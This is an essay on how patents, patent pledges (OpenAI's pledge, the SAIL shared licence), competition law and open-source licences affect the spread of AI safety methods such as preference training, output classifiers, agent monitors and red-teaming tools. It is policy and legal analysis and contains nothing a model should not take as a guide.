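Nobody seems to have measured how often owners turn defensive patents against others, or how much harm this does. Hall and Ziedonis left open whether large portfolios burden innovation or help companies exchange technology. But for a safety method that its inventor would have published anyway, the critics have the better argument, because the patent leaves other developers dependent on the goodwill of whoever owns it.

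### The effect of a stock-market listing

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could change what the company does with its patents, and the incentives would be much the same for OpenAI.

Companies have some reason to collect patents before they go public. In the Berkeley survey, software executives rated improving their chance of going public 1.97 on average as a reason for patenting, where 2 meant moderately important. Their ratings were mostly guesses about what investors want, since only 2% of the software companies had gone public. Anthropic acquired nearly all of its patents from others, which is consistent with wanting to reassure investors, but also with wanting to be able to countersue.

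A lawsuit may hurt a company more after it lists its shares, because the suit can frighten shareholders. Suppose that this adds $5 million to the cost of being sued in the example of A and B. If both companies are listed, a suit and countersuit would cost each of them $19 million instead of $14 million, so they have even more reason not to sue each other. But an assertion entity could demand up to $25 million to drop its case, instead of $20 million. Listing could therefore make large developers less likely to sue each other, but also make them more attractive targets for everyone else.

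Shareholders might also press a company to earn money from patents it had promised to hold in reserve. This isn't inevitable for a listed company, since Google was listed throughout the period when it described its patents as defensive. The pressure is likely to be greatest when the company's main business is doing badly, because the company then needs licence fees more and has fewer sales to lose in a countersuit.

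## Patent pledges and shared licences among AI companies

A developer that holds its patents only for defence can promise its rivals that it will use them only that way, and rivals who trust the promise can use its methods without asking permission. OpenAI made such a promise in October 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others instead signed a contract that lets each of them use the others' patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Claude.

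### OpenAI's pledge, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is two short paragraphs long, and only the last sentence contains a specific commitment.

OpenAI's patent pledge begins, "We pledge to only use our patents defensively". It lists no patents, so it seems to cover all of OpenAI's patents, including any it files or buys later. But OpenAI doesn't define "defensively". The word could mean suing only a company that has already sued OpenAI over a patent. It could also cover answering a demand for royalties with a counter-demand, as a reader commenting on Crouch's blog post about the pledge pointed out.

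OpenAI's patent pledge applies only "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim", and OpenAI doesn't limit this to patent claims. The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and xAI sued it over trade secrets, so on a literal reading neither can rely on the pledge. A judge has since dismissed xAI's case, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a company regains its protection once a dispute ends.

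A party also loses protection if it starts "a proceeding". This could include asking the patent office to cancel one of OpenAI's patents, so a developer that challenges a patent it suspects is invalid might lose the pledge's protection. The same goes for anyone who helps "someone else in such activities against us", which might include an expert witness.

The last condition of OpenAI's pledge is that a party must not "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that this could apply to any company that competes with OpenAI or criticises it. It could even apply to a company whose model gives poor answers to customers it shares with OpenAI. If competing counts as harm, the pledge is nearly worthless, because the companies most likely to use OpenAI's methods are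 its competitors.

A court would probably resist that reading, since OpenAI says in the previous sentence that it supports other people developing AI models. "Harm" more naturally means something like fraud or hacking. Still, a researcher who publishes a way around ChatGPT's safeguards harms OpenAI in an ordinary sense of the word, so a cautious lawyer couldn't promise the researcher protection.

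### What the pledge is worth

MBHB calls OpenAI's pledge an aspiration rather than an obligation, because OpenAI received nothing in exchange for it and can change or withdraw it at any time. A company that buys OpenAI's patents probably wouldn't have to honour it either. MBHB and Crouch thought OpenAI had few patents to pledge, and MBHB found only 11 granted US patents in October 2024. That objection is weaker now, since PatentVest counted 69 patent families in July 2026.

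Law professor Shubha Ghosh also doubted that the pledge had legal backing, but noted that OpenAI would lose credibility by breaking it, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge*. That loss may be serious for a company that has to recruit researchers, many of whom dislike software patents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have sued anyone over a patent. Because the pledge doesn't list the patents it covers, OpenAI can't quietly leave out its most valuable ones.

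MBHB overstates the risk in claiming that the pledge would give an accused infringer no defence, because American courts recognise a defence called equitable estoppel. The accused company has to show that the patent owner led it to believe that the owner would not enforce the patent, that it relied on this belief, and that it would suffer material harm if the owner could now sue. A public pledge is good evidence on the first point. Records showing that a developer read the pledge before it built its product would help it show reliance.

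A British case suggests how a court might treat a patent pledge that a company later withdraws. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that it wouldn't enforce its Covid-19 patents against other makers of pandemic vaccines "while the pandemic continues". In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to poorer countries. It then sued Pfizer and BioNTech. In July 2024 the High Court in London held that the 2020 statement was a consent that Moderna could withdraw, and that it had done so in March 2022, more than a year before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had no permission for what they sold after March 2022.

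OpenAI's pledge has no end date. By the same reasoning, a British court would probably let OpenAI withdraw it at any time, but protect what a rival had done before the withdrawal. Relying on the pledge is therefore a small risk for a developer that could replace a patented filter within a month, and a bigger one for a developer that would need a year to rebuild its monitoring system. American courts don't have to follow the British ruling.

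### IBM's and Google's pledges

Older technology companies have made firmer promises. In 2005 IBM pledged not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software. Crouch contrasts this pledge with OpenAI's because IBM made it irrevocable, except for parties that sue over open-source software.

The pledge came into question in 2010, when IBM sent TurboHercules, a French start-up whose open-source software imitated IBM's mainframe computers, a list of patents it might be infringing. Two of them were among the 500, which anyone could check by comparing the letter with the public list of pledged patents. After programmers protested, IBM said that it stood by the pledge and would not use any of the 500 against open-source software.

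Google followed in 2013 with its Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge, which began with ten patents on processing large amounts of data. Google promised not to sue users, distributors or developers of open-source software over the listed patents unless they attacked first. It called the promise irrevocable apart from that exception. It also said it would require any buyer of the patents to accept the pledge in writing, whereas OpenAI's pledge doesn't mention buyers.

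OpenAI's pledge is broader than IBM's and Google's because it isn't limited to listed patents or open-source software. A company that sells a closed-source monitoring product might therefore benefit from OpenAI's pledge, but not from the other two. However, IBM and Google gave up the right to withdraw their pledges, which probably matters more than breadth to a developer planning several years ahead.

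### Who joined the shared licence

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch on 8 April 2026. Its founding board members are Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech. eBay and TD Bank Group joined as board observers. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma joined as ordinary members. Canon and Fujitsu have joined since. Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) counted 11 members on 23 November, which matches the original nine plus those two.

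OpenAI and Google still seem to be outside the patent commons. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) listed both as non-members in April, along with Nvidia and xAI, and none of them answered a request for comment. OpenAI's absence is more puzzling than Google's, because Google has many more AI patents to share. OpenAI has already pledged to use its patents only defensively, so it would give up little by joining and would gain access to far more patents than it owns. Perhaps it doesn't want to make a permanent commitment.

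SAIL members pay $25,000 a year, though early-stage companies may get a discount. The fee is a little less than software start-ups in the 2008 Berkeley survey reported paying for a single patent. Members owe one another no royalties. In the earlier example, a developer gave up a monitoring system because three patent owners each wanted $0.8 million. If all four companies belonged to SAIL and the patents qualified, the developer could use the system for the price of its membership.

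The contributions are very unequal. According to LexisNexis data that Scherer reports, IBM owned about 60% of the patents likely to qualify in April and Microsoft 32%, while Anthropic owned 0.3%. Anthropic gained access to roughly 300 times as many qualifying patents as it contributed. But it committed about 41% of its portfolio, compared with 4.3% for IBM, 3% for Microsoft and 1.7% for Meta.

SAIL's own headline numbers are much less informative because they appear to include inventions of every kind. Its launch statement mentions more than 33,000 patent families that its members have filed or acquired since 2019. According to Mondaq, the total rose above 62,000 when Canon, which makes cameras and printers, joined. SAIL now advertises more than 68,000 patents. If between 1.7% and 4.3% of the original 33,000 families qualified, the licence would have covered roughly 560 to 1,400 of them.

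### What members give and get

Each member grants the others a worldwide, non-exclusive licence to use its patents for covered AI technologies. It also releases them from liability for past infringement that the licence would have allowed, which Mondaq notes can matter as much to a new member as the licence itself. Unlike the licence, this release extends to a member's customers and distributors. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) adds that members can't transfer the licence or sublicense the patents.

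Members may still sue one another, but they risk losing their licence. A patent owner can suspend a member that:

- sues it for patent infringement over covered AI technologies;
- challenges the validity of one of its licensed patents, except in response to such a suit; or
- materially helps somebody else do either of these things.

The suspension takes effect 30 days after written notice, unless the member drops or settles the case first. If Meta sued IBM and received notice on 10 March, it would have until 9 April to drop or settle the case. Throughout the suspension, Meta would still have to license its own patents to the others. It isn't clear whether it would automatically get its licence back when the case ended. A fourth ground covers members on a US government restricted list and takes effect at once if keeping the licence would break export-control law.

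The rules on leaving favour the members who stay. A company that leaves can't take back the licences it granted, which continue for everyone who was a member at the time and extend to later patents that claim priority to the licensed ones. But it normally loses the licences it received. The main exception is a company that withdraws voluntarily after at least three years as a paying member, which keeps its licence to patents with priority dates up to its departure. A member that votes against an amendment to the agreement can also preserve its rights under the old terms.

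Suppose a start-up that sells a tool for monitoring AI agents joins SAIL in January 2027, and Google buys it in 2030. Unless Google or one of its affiliates joins within six months, the start-up counts as having withdrawn under the agreement. It loses its licence even though it has paid for more than three years, while Anthropic and the other members keep theirs. A sale to a venture-capital or private-equity firm wouldn't trigger this rule.

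Whoever buys a member's patents has to respect the licences on them, and under American bankruptcy law the other members can keep their licences if the owner goes bankrupt. SAIL's founders were worried about assertion entities, which buy patents in order to sue over them. Such a firm could still buy IBM's patents and sue OpenAI, but it couldn't sue Anthropic over anything the licence covers. SAIL doesn't pay for members' legal defence, though, or protect them from patent owners that never joined, such as the University of Tennessee Research Foundation.

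### Three definitions

Whether a member may use a particular safety method depends on three definitions in the agreement, which Legal 500 sets out in order.

**Subject Patents** are, with some exclusions, all the patents and patent applications that a member owns or has the right to license at any time while it belongs to SAIL. They can be in any field.

**Covered AI Technologies** are activities, not patents. They include foundation models, which the agreement defines by three features: training on broad data at scale, general abilities that people can adapt to many different tasks, and support for specific applications without complete retraining. They also include software and services "specifically designed or substantially modified to primarily serve" one of four purposes:

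1. training, fine-tuning or adapting models;
2. testing, verifying or monitoring models or their outputs;
3. connecting models to other software; and
4. safety mechanisms, controls on capabilities, or oversight.

Hardware, end-user applications, user interfaces and domain-specific implementations are outside.

**Licensed Patents** are the Subject Patents that a company would infringe by making, using or selling a covered technology, alone or combined with an ordinary item such as a standard computer.

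Suppose IBM owns a patent on compressing long lists of numbers. This is a Subject Patent, like nearly all of IBM's patents. If compressing a foundation model's parameters would infringe it, it's also a Licensed Patent, and Microsoft can use the method for that purpose. The licence covers only that use, so Canon would still need IBM's permission to put the same method in a camera.

### Four safety methods under the agreement

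Suppose that one SAIL member patents each of the methods below and another member wants to use it.

| Method | Licensed for a general-purpose model? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Yes | Models built for a single field |
| Evaluation harness | Yes | Tools that mostly test other software |
| Output classifier | Probably | Classifiers that also check what people write |
| Agent monitor built into a product | Partly, at best | Where the monitor ends and the application begins |

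The agreement most clearly covers preference training, which adjusts a model according to people's choices between its answers, because it covers both foundation models and the software used to train them. A developer that used the method on a model that only reads X-rays might not be covered, because that model lacks the required range of abilities. Coverage is less clear for a general model fine-tuned for a hospital, because fine-tuning is a covered purpose but the result could count as a domain-specific implementation. The agreement doesn't define "broad" data or "a wide range" of tasks, so Legal 500 expects members to argue about what it covers.

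An evaluation harness is software that tests a model and scores its answers. A harness written for foundation models clearly serves the second purpose on the list, but a general tool that engineers mostly use to test websites doesn't, even if it can also test a chatbot, because testing models isn't its primary purpose. The licence covers only the member and its qualifying affiliates, so an outside testing firm would have to join SAIL or get permission elsewhere.

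An output classifier is often a small model that does one job, so it isn't a foundation model. It still qualifies if its main purpose is to check a foundation model's answers, which is both monitoring and a safety mechanism. But if Meta, which also runs social networks, built a classifier to screen users' posts and then used it on a chatbot too, another member could argue that the classifier primarily serves the social network and that Meta needs a separate licence.

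The agent monitor is the hardest case because the agreement covers oversight tools but excludes end-user applications, and a monitor built into an office assistant is arguably both. Such a monitor might read each action the agent plans to take, estimate its danger and block the most dangerous actions. If the patent claims only those steps, a member has a good argument that the patent is licensed, at least when the monitor is a separate component that could also work elsewhere. If the claim also requires a window in which the user approves risky actions, a company infringes only when it includes that window. The agreement excludes user interfaces, so the patent probably isn't licensed for that use.

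A member can therefore keep a monitoring method largely to itself by including the interface in the patent claim. This narrows the claim, but companies that sell products often file such claims anyway. For example, OpenAI's application for a safety check on computer-using agents describes the check as part of a window laid over the user's screen. SAIL may help least with the monitoring methods closest to the customer, which are also the ones whose patents are easiest to enforce.

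The Open Invention Network, on which SAIL is modelled, avoids much of this uncertainty by listing the software it covers, so a developer can look up whether a package is included. The network began in 2005 to protect Linux and other open-source software, and has more than 4,000 members. In January it announced that its latest list added over 650 software packages (Open Invention Network, 2026). It also remains free for individuals and small businesses, which makes it more accessible than SAIL to volunteers who maintain testing tools. Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft have committed to its new terms. But the network left AI technologies out of an earlier update, a decision its chief executive defended in Managing IP's *‘Wait and see’*.

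### Do free patents spread methods?

The closest thing to a test of this question comes from environmental technology. In 2008 IBM, Nokia, Sony and the postage-machine company Pitney Bowes started the Eco-Patent Commons, whose members let anyone use certain patents free of charge for environmental purposes. By the time it closed in 2016, companies had contributed 248 patents on 94 inventions.

In *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology* (2013), Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers compared early contributions to the Eco-Patent Commons with similar patents outside it. They used citations in later patents as a sign that other inventors were building on the technology, and thought the commons could still help useful inventions to spread. Jorge Contreras, Hall and Helmers repeated the work with more years of data in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Eco-Patent Commons* (2018) and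 found that the commons had not increased the spread of the pledged inventions. They also found organisational problems. For instance, users did not have to register, so members had little idea whether anyone was using the patents.

Citations would not record a factory's adoption of a cleaner process if the factory patented nothing, so the true effect may have been larger than the study could detect. The result is still plausible, because a patent only outlines a method, and a company that wants to use it may also need advice from the inventor, who had no financial reason to give any. Companies may also have donated patents that few others wanted.

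IBM's 2005 pledge seems to have had a larger effect. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016) found in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* that start-ups launched open-source products more often in software markets where IBM and others had pledged more patents, especially where a few companies owned most of the patents. Patent pledges may therefore help most when companies already know how to use a method but avoid it for fear of a lawsuit.

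Permission to use a patented method is more useful for monitoring tools than for alignment training. A start-up can read how an output classifier works and may only need permission to sell one. Permission to use a secret training recipe isn't much use without the details, and SAIL members don't have to share models, training data or trade secrets. Anthropic published its best-known alignment method before SAIL existed and doesn't appear to have patented it, so SAIL has probably done nothing to spread that method.

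### Competition law

Rivals that share patents must not break competition law. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, compares SAIL with patent pools going back to the 19th-century sewing-machine industry. In 2017 guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that pools can help competition by combining technologies that are all needed for a product and by avoiding expensive lawsuits. Pools do harm when they combine competing technologies and fix their price, or when members with market power shut out rivals who can't compete without the patents.

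SAIL looks fairly safe on price because it charges no royalties. It's also open to almost any company that accepts its terms. However, Linda Biel, managing director of Jamster Capital, the firm hired to run SAIL, told Scherer that SAIL didn't want to admit companies with a history of disrespecting intellectual property.

SAIL's rule letting a patent owner suspend a member for challenging the owner's patents could cause more trouble in Europe. The European Commission's 2014 guidelines on technology licensing allowed a pool to punish a challenger only by withdrawing its licence to the patents of the company it had challenged. According to Mondaq, a suspended SAIL member loses its licence to the other members' patents generally. If so, suspension goes further than the guidelines allowed.

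Sharing patents can also make companies less eager to invent. The US government thought this had happened with car pollution controls, a technology meant to protect the public. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on these controls without royalties. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay installing the equipment and to avoid competing to make cleaner cars. The companies settled later that year without admitting guilt, and the settlement ended the agreement.

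AI developers could be tempted in the same way if a safety method makes a model slower or less useful, because as long as no company adopts the method, none of them loses customers to a faster rival. The most serious part of the accusation against the carmakers was that they coordinated what they built and when they released it, which SAIL doesn't require its members to do. A member has less to gain from patenting a better safety method, since it can't charge the others for it, but it can still use the method first or keep the details secret.

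### Licences with ethical conditions

A patent owner can also influence how others use a technology by attaching conditions to the licence. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its gene-editing patents to Monsanto for use in agriculture. The licence forbade Monsanto to use them for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, or to make plants that produce sterile seeds. A developer could likewise license a red-teaming method only to companies that promised to fix the dangerous faults they found with it.

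A patent owner acting alone can usually set such a condition, because it could have refused a licence altogether. However, the condition is much harder to enforce against later buyers. Once a licensed company sells a product, US patent law no longer lets the patent owner control what the buyer does with it, so the owner has to rely on contracts.

A group of competitors has less freedom, as a 1961 US Supreme Court case about gas burners shows. The American Gas Association tested burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners claimed that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors had a say in them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The court ruled that these claims, if true, described an illegal boycott. A patent pool that required its members to pass a safety test could face the same complaint from a developer that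 failed.

Arguing that its test protects the public may not be enough to defend the pool under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The pool would be easier to defend if independent experts wrote the test, the criteria were public and objective, and any company that passed could join. It would be easier still if developers could license the patents directly from their owners.

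SAIL has no such condition. Its agreement allows a membership to be ended or a licence suspended only for a change of control, withdrawal, non-payment, a breach of certain warranties, or one of the triggers for defensive suspension. So if a member released a dangerous model, the others would still have to license their patents to it, including any on the safeguards it had left out.

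## How safety methods spread through papers, patents and released code

A licence like SAIL's reduces the risk of a lawsuit, but a developer still has to learn how a safety method works. The developer can read a paper or a patent, download code, ask another developer, or hire someone who has used the method.

| Channel | When others learn of the method | What they learn | Permission to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
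| Paper | As soon as the researchers post it | The main steps and results, often without the data or exact settings | None, though the paper blocks later patents on what it discloses |
| Published patent application | Usually 18 months after the first filing | In law, enough for a skilled person to reproduce it; in practice, often less | None, and the owner may be able to forbid it |
| Released code | When the developer releases it | A working version | Copyright permission; patent permission depends on the licence |
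| Direct sharing | At once, but only for those invited | Whatever the developers choose to share | Whatever they agree |
| Staff who move | When somebody changes jobs | Practical skill, including what failed | None, and trade-secret law limits what they can pass on |

Papers and code are the fastest channels open to everyone, and code shows details that a paper leaves vague. People who change jobs can also pass on what their old team tried and gave up on, which a patent application doesn't have to describe. Developers sometimes publish such lessons. In May 2023, Anthropic explained that short, broad principles had worked better in Constitutional AI than long, specific ones. The trained model was sometimes preachy, so the company added principles to discourage this.

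### How two alignment methods spread

Preference training spread through papers, shared data and researchers who changed employers. Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind posted the original paper in June 2017. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic in 2021, and a third, Jan Leike, has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn. In early 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. That April, Anthropic published its own version, along with some of its data on people's preferences. In July 2023 Meta reported training its Llama 2 chat models on human feedback, some of it from Anthropic's data.

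Constitutional AI took much less time to reach other developers:

- **15 December 2022:** Anthropic's researchers posted their paper.
- **9 May 2023:** Anthropic published the principles it used for Claude. It had adapted some of them from DeepMind's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, so ideas were moving in both directions.
- **September 2023:** Google researchers reported that feedback from a model worked about as well as human feedback for training another model to summarise text.
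- **December 2023:** Google's report on its first Gemini models described a way of making safety training data that was loosely inspired by Constitutional AI. Google's content policies served as the principles.
- **February 2024:** Hugging Face published code and data for applying the method to a small open model.

Google had therefore adopted a version of the method within a year. If Anthropic had filed a patent application on 15 December 2022 and published no paper, the patent office would normally have published the application in June 2024, six months after Google's report.

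This is an unusually well-documented success. Other developers may have copied the method without saying so, and companies rarely write about methods they decided not to adopt. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have a patent on this method, so its history can't show how much a patent would have slowed its spread.

### Do researchers learn from patents?

In October 2010, the law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette emailed 1,078 nanotechnology researchers to ask whether they read patents, and she analysed 211 replies. Of these respondents, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for their research. Among those who had looked for technical information in patents, 60% found something useful.

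But only 38% of the patent readers thought they or another specialist could reproduce the inventions without more information. Readers complained about legal jargon, missing steps and late publication. Ouellette also asked a physicist who had built a tiny resonator to review four patents and applications on similar devices. The physicist thought only one gave a skilled reader enough detail to build the device.

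Ouellette (2017), in *Who reads patents?*, found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry use patents for technical information more than researchers elsewhere. This may be because a chemical patent often gives a formula and a recipe, while a software patent can describe a system in very general terms. Chien, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*, criticises the average patent for its legalese and vague language, and IPKat made a similar complaint about OpenAI's patents.

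Still, patents can be useful. When Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed research managers at American manufacturers in 1994, 49% called patents a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project, and 62% said the same of publications.

Surveys depend on what people remember, so economists have also measured what happens when patents become easier to read. Before the internet, an American inventor who lived far from Washington could search the full collection only at a patent library. There were 20 in 1975, and by 1997 every state had at least one. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around new patent libraries with the areas around similar libraries in the same state that held government documents but not patents.

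Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison areas. The researchers' preferred estimate was 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was strongest in chemistry and much weaker more than 50 miles away. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the area but not to American patents in general, which suggests local inventors were picking up ideas from elsewhere.

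Libraries applied to join the scheme, so the result could be distorted if some applied because they expected a local boom in inventing. That seems unlikely, because Furman and colleagues found similar patenting rates in the two groups of areas before the patent libraries opened.

Earlier publication also helps. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted them, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. A 1999 law required publication after 18 months for applications filed from 29 November 2000, unless the applicant gave up on foreign patents. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) compared each of 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003 with a European application for the same invention, which the European office published after 18 months both before and after the change.

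Under the new law, later patents cited American patents 14.7% more over ten years, and patents received their first few citations 25% to 29% sooner. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications, and closely related patents overlapped less, so companies were probably wasting less effort duplicating others' inventions. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) put the average gain in speed at about a year and a half, down from two years in their earlier draft.

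Citations are an imperfect measure of learning. American patent applicants have to disclose relevant earlier patents they know of, and examiners add others, so an engineer may never have read the patents that her application cites.

A published application can also help a patent owner find licensees. Hegde and Luo (2018) found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that the same change in the law brought forward licensing deals in the biomedical industry by about 10 months on average. But many licences give the buyer no new knowledge, because a company that pays a fee demanded by a patent owner is usually paying to continue what it was already doing. People who handle such demands say this is true even when the owner is a university or makes its own products.

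These results probably overstate how much AI developers learn from patents. The libraries helped chemists most. The 1999 law cut the wait from several years to 18 months, which is still a long time in AI. Most published safety research appears in papers well before any matching patent application. The exceptions are methods that nobody published elsewhere, perhaps including OpenAI's safety check for agents that operate a computer.

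### When a patent follows a paper

A patent granted after a paper has explained a method can still discourage people from building on it. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, tested this with 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. For 169 of them, the US patent office later granted a patent on the same discovery, on average about three years after publication. Until then, other scientists could read and use the discovery without anyone having the right to stop them.

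Citations to these articles fell by 9% to 17% after the patents were granted, compared with the trend for similar articles without patents. The published version of the study, Murray and Stern (2007), gave a range of roughly 10% to 20%. The decline grew with time and was largest for articles by researchers at public institutions.

It isn't clear why citations fell. Some scientists may have changed subject, while others may have done the work without publishing it. In at least one well-known case, the problem was the demands made by the chemical company DuPont, which held an exclusive licence to Harvard's patent on a mouse that easily developed cancer. DuPont demanded rights over later discoveries that scientists made with the mouse, and wanted to review their publications.

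Murray and Stern's findings are consistent with those of Hegde and colleagues. Hegde and colleagues measured the effect of telling people about an invention sooner, while Murray and Stern measured the effect of a right to exclude people who already knew about it. Murray and Stern's study is therefore a better guide to a method that is already public, such as automated red-teaming. However, it covers biologists, who often need physical materials from a patent owner, whereas AI researchers can usually write the code themselves.

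### Why engineers may avoid patents

Courts can triple the damages for wilful infringement, which usually requires that the company knew about the patent. An engineer who reads a rival's patent can therefore make a lawsuit more expensive for her employer.

In a hypothetical case, a developer would owe $2 million in damages for infringing a patent on a monitoring method, but could owe up to $6 million if the infringement was wilful. If letting an engineer read the patent raises the chance of paying the extra $4 million by one percentage point, the expected cost is $40,000. The engineer probably won't save the developer that much by reading a patent that vaguely describes a method a paper already explains.

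Companies used to worry even more about learning about relevant patents. Under older rules, a company that learned of one was expected to buy a lawyer's opinion, which cost $20,000 to $100,000 per patent. In 2007 the Federal Circuit made wilfulness much harder to prove and said companies didn't need an opinion. Congress later barred patent owners from using the lack of an opinion as proof of wilfulness. But in 2016, in *Halo v. Pulse*, the US Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's test as too rigid, so the infringer's actual knowledge matters more again. Knowing about a patent still isn't enough to make infringement wilful.

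Surveys suggest that few researchers think about the legal risks of patents. Of the 134 patent readers who answered Ouellette's question in 2010, only six worried about the legal effects of reading patents, and only three of those mentioned liability for infringement. When Ouellette looked at more fields in 2017, she again found few researchers who were deterred. Many academics ignore patents. In another survey, 77 of 85 agricultural biologists at American universities had not checked once in five years whether a tool they might need was patented.

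But about three-quarters of the nanotechnology researchers worked in academic laboratories, and only 8% in industry. A large AI developer has more money to lose than an academic laboratory, and more lawyers to warn its staff about reading patents. One industrial chemist told Ouellette that staff at the chemist's company read a patent only when an attorney gave them one to answer a specific question.

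If AI developers have similar rules, a patent could bar them from using a safety method without helping them learn it. Their engineers would learn the method from a paper, build it into a product, and find out about the patent only when its owner's lawyers contacted them.

### What open licences say about patents

Released code shows a method in full detail, but its licence may leave users unsure about patents. The two most common licences for safety tools treat patents very differently.

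Under the Apache 2.0 licence, each contributor to a project expressly licenses users to practise any of the contributor's patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, either alone or combined with the project. This patent licence is free and permanent, but a user that sues anyone for patent infringement over the software loses its patent licences for that software on the day it files the suit. The user keeps its copyright licence, so it can still copy the code.

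The MIT licence is much shorter and doesn't mention patents. It lets people "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes using it and selling copies. A user can argue that a company which grants these rights has implicitly promised not to sue over its own patents, and American courts recognise implied patent licences. But no court seems to have decided what an implied patent licence would cover under the MIT licence, and it might not cover a heavily modified version of the software. The MIT licence also has no penalty for suing over patents.

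| Tool | What it does | Licence | What a user can safely assume about patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Runs evaluations of language models | MIT | No express permission, though a lawsuit by the institute seems very unlikely |
| Petri (Anthropic) | Has one model probe another for bad behaviour and a third grade the results | MIT | No express permission, but a good argument that Anthropic implied it |
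| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Automates attacks on AI systems | MIT | The same argument against Microsoft; SAIL members may also have an express licence |
| garak (Nvidia) | Scans language models for weaknesses | Apache 2.0 | Express permission from Nvidia and other contributors for their contributions |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Classifies content under a policy that the user writes | Apache 2.0 | Express permission from OpenAI to run and share the released model |

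In practice, the MIT-licensed tools are safer to use than the table may suggest. A company that gave away a testing tool and then sued people for using it would damage its reputation, and the users could argue that it had misled them.

Neither licence protects users from patents owned by someone who hasn't contributed to the code. Petri and PyRIT can both have one model write prompts for another and then grade the answers, which looks a lot like claim 1 of the red-teaming application published in July 2023. If the patent office granted that claim unchanged, the patent's owner might be able to sue people who run these tools.

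The Apache patent licence also covers only the released software. A developer that studies garak and then writes a scanner from scratch can't rely on the licence. Similarly, anyone may run gpt-oss-safeguard, but a developer that trains a new classifier with a method OpenAI has patented would need separate permission, such as OpenAI's patent pledge.

Software licences fit AI models less well, because a model consists mostly of numbers, which copyright may not protect. The Linux Foundation (2026) released the OpenMDW-1.1 licence on 28 May to cover models and their code, documentation and data. Nvidia plans to use it for future releases in four families of open models, including Nemotron.

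According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, OpenMDW-1.1 grants users copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in a single document. Users lose those rights if they file or join a lawsuit claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or a copyright. For example, a newspaper that used a Nemotron model could lose the right to use it by claiming in court that the model infringed the copyright in its articles. A copyright suit does not end a user's rights under Apache 2.0. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over a standard licence such as Apache 2.0.

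### Direct sharing between developers

Some safety information is too dangerous to publish. If a developer discovers a new way to get past the safeguards on most models, a paper about it would help attackers as well as other developers. The developer can warn its competitors privately instead.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly for this purpose, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by running their own safety tests on each other's models and publishing the results.

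On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, NDTV Profit reports. He compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety and said the three companies didn't need an exemption from antitrust law. The same day Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for one. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors.

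Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. NDTV Profit reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the end of the year.

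Lehane and Ferguson could both be right, because they may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. If OpenAI gave its rivals a test for dangerous hacking skills and each decided for itself whether to use it, consumers would lose little. If the three companies also agreed on when to release their next models, they would be restricting competition, even if they did it for safety. The senators' exemption would fairly clearly cover the hacking test, but it might not cover an ordinary method for making a chatbot less abusive.

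Direct sharing has two other drawbacks. Smaller developers don't attend the meetings, so they depend on the large ones to publish what they learn. Sharing can also increase the recipient's legal risk unless the companies agree on patents too. If Google explained a monitoring method to OpenAI and mentioned that it had patented it, OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know about the patent.

### Secrecy, cost and access

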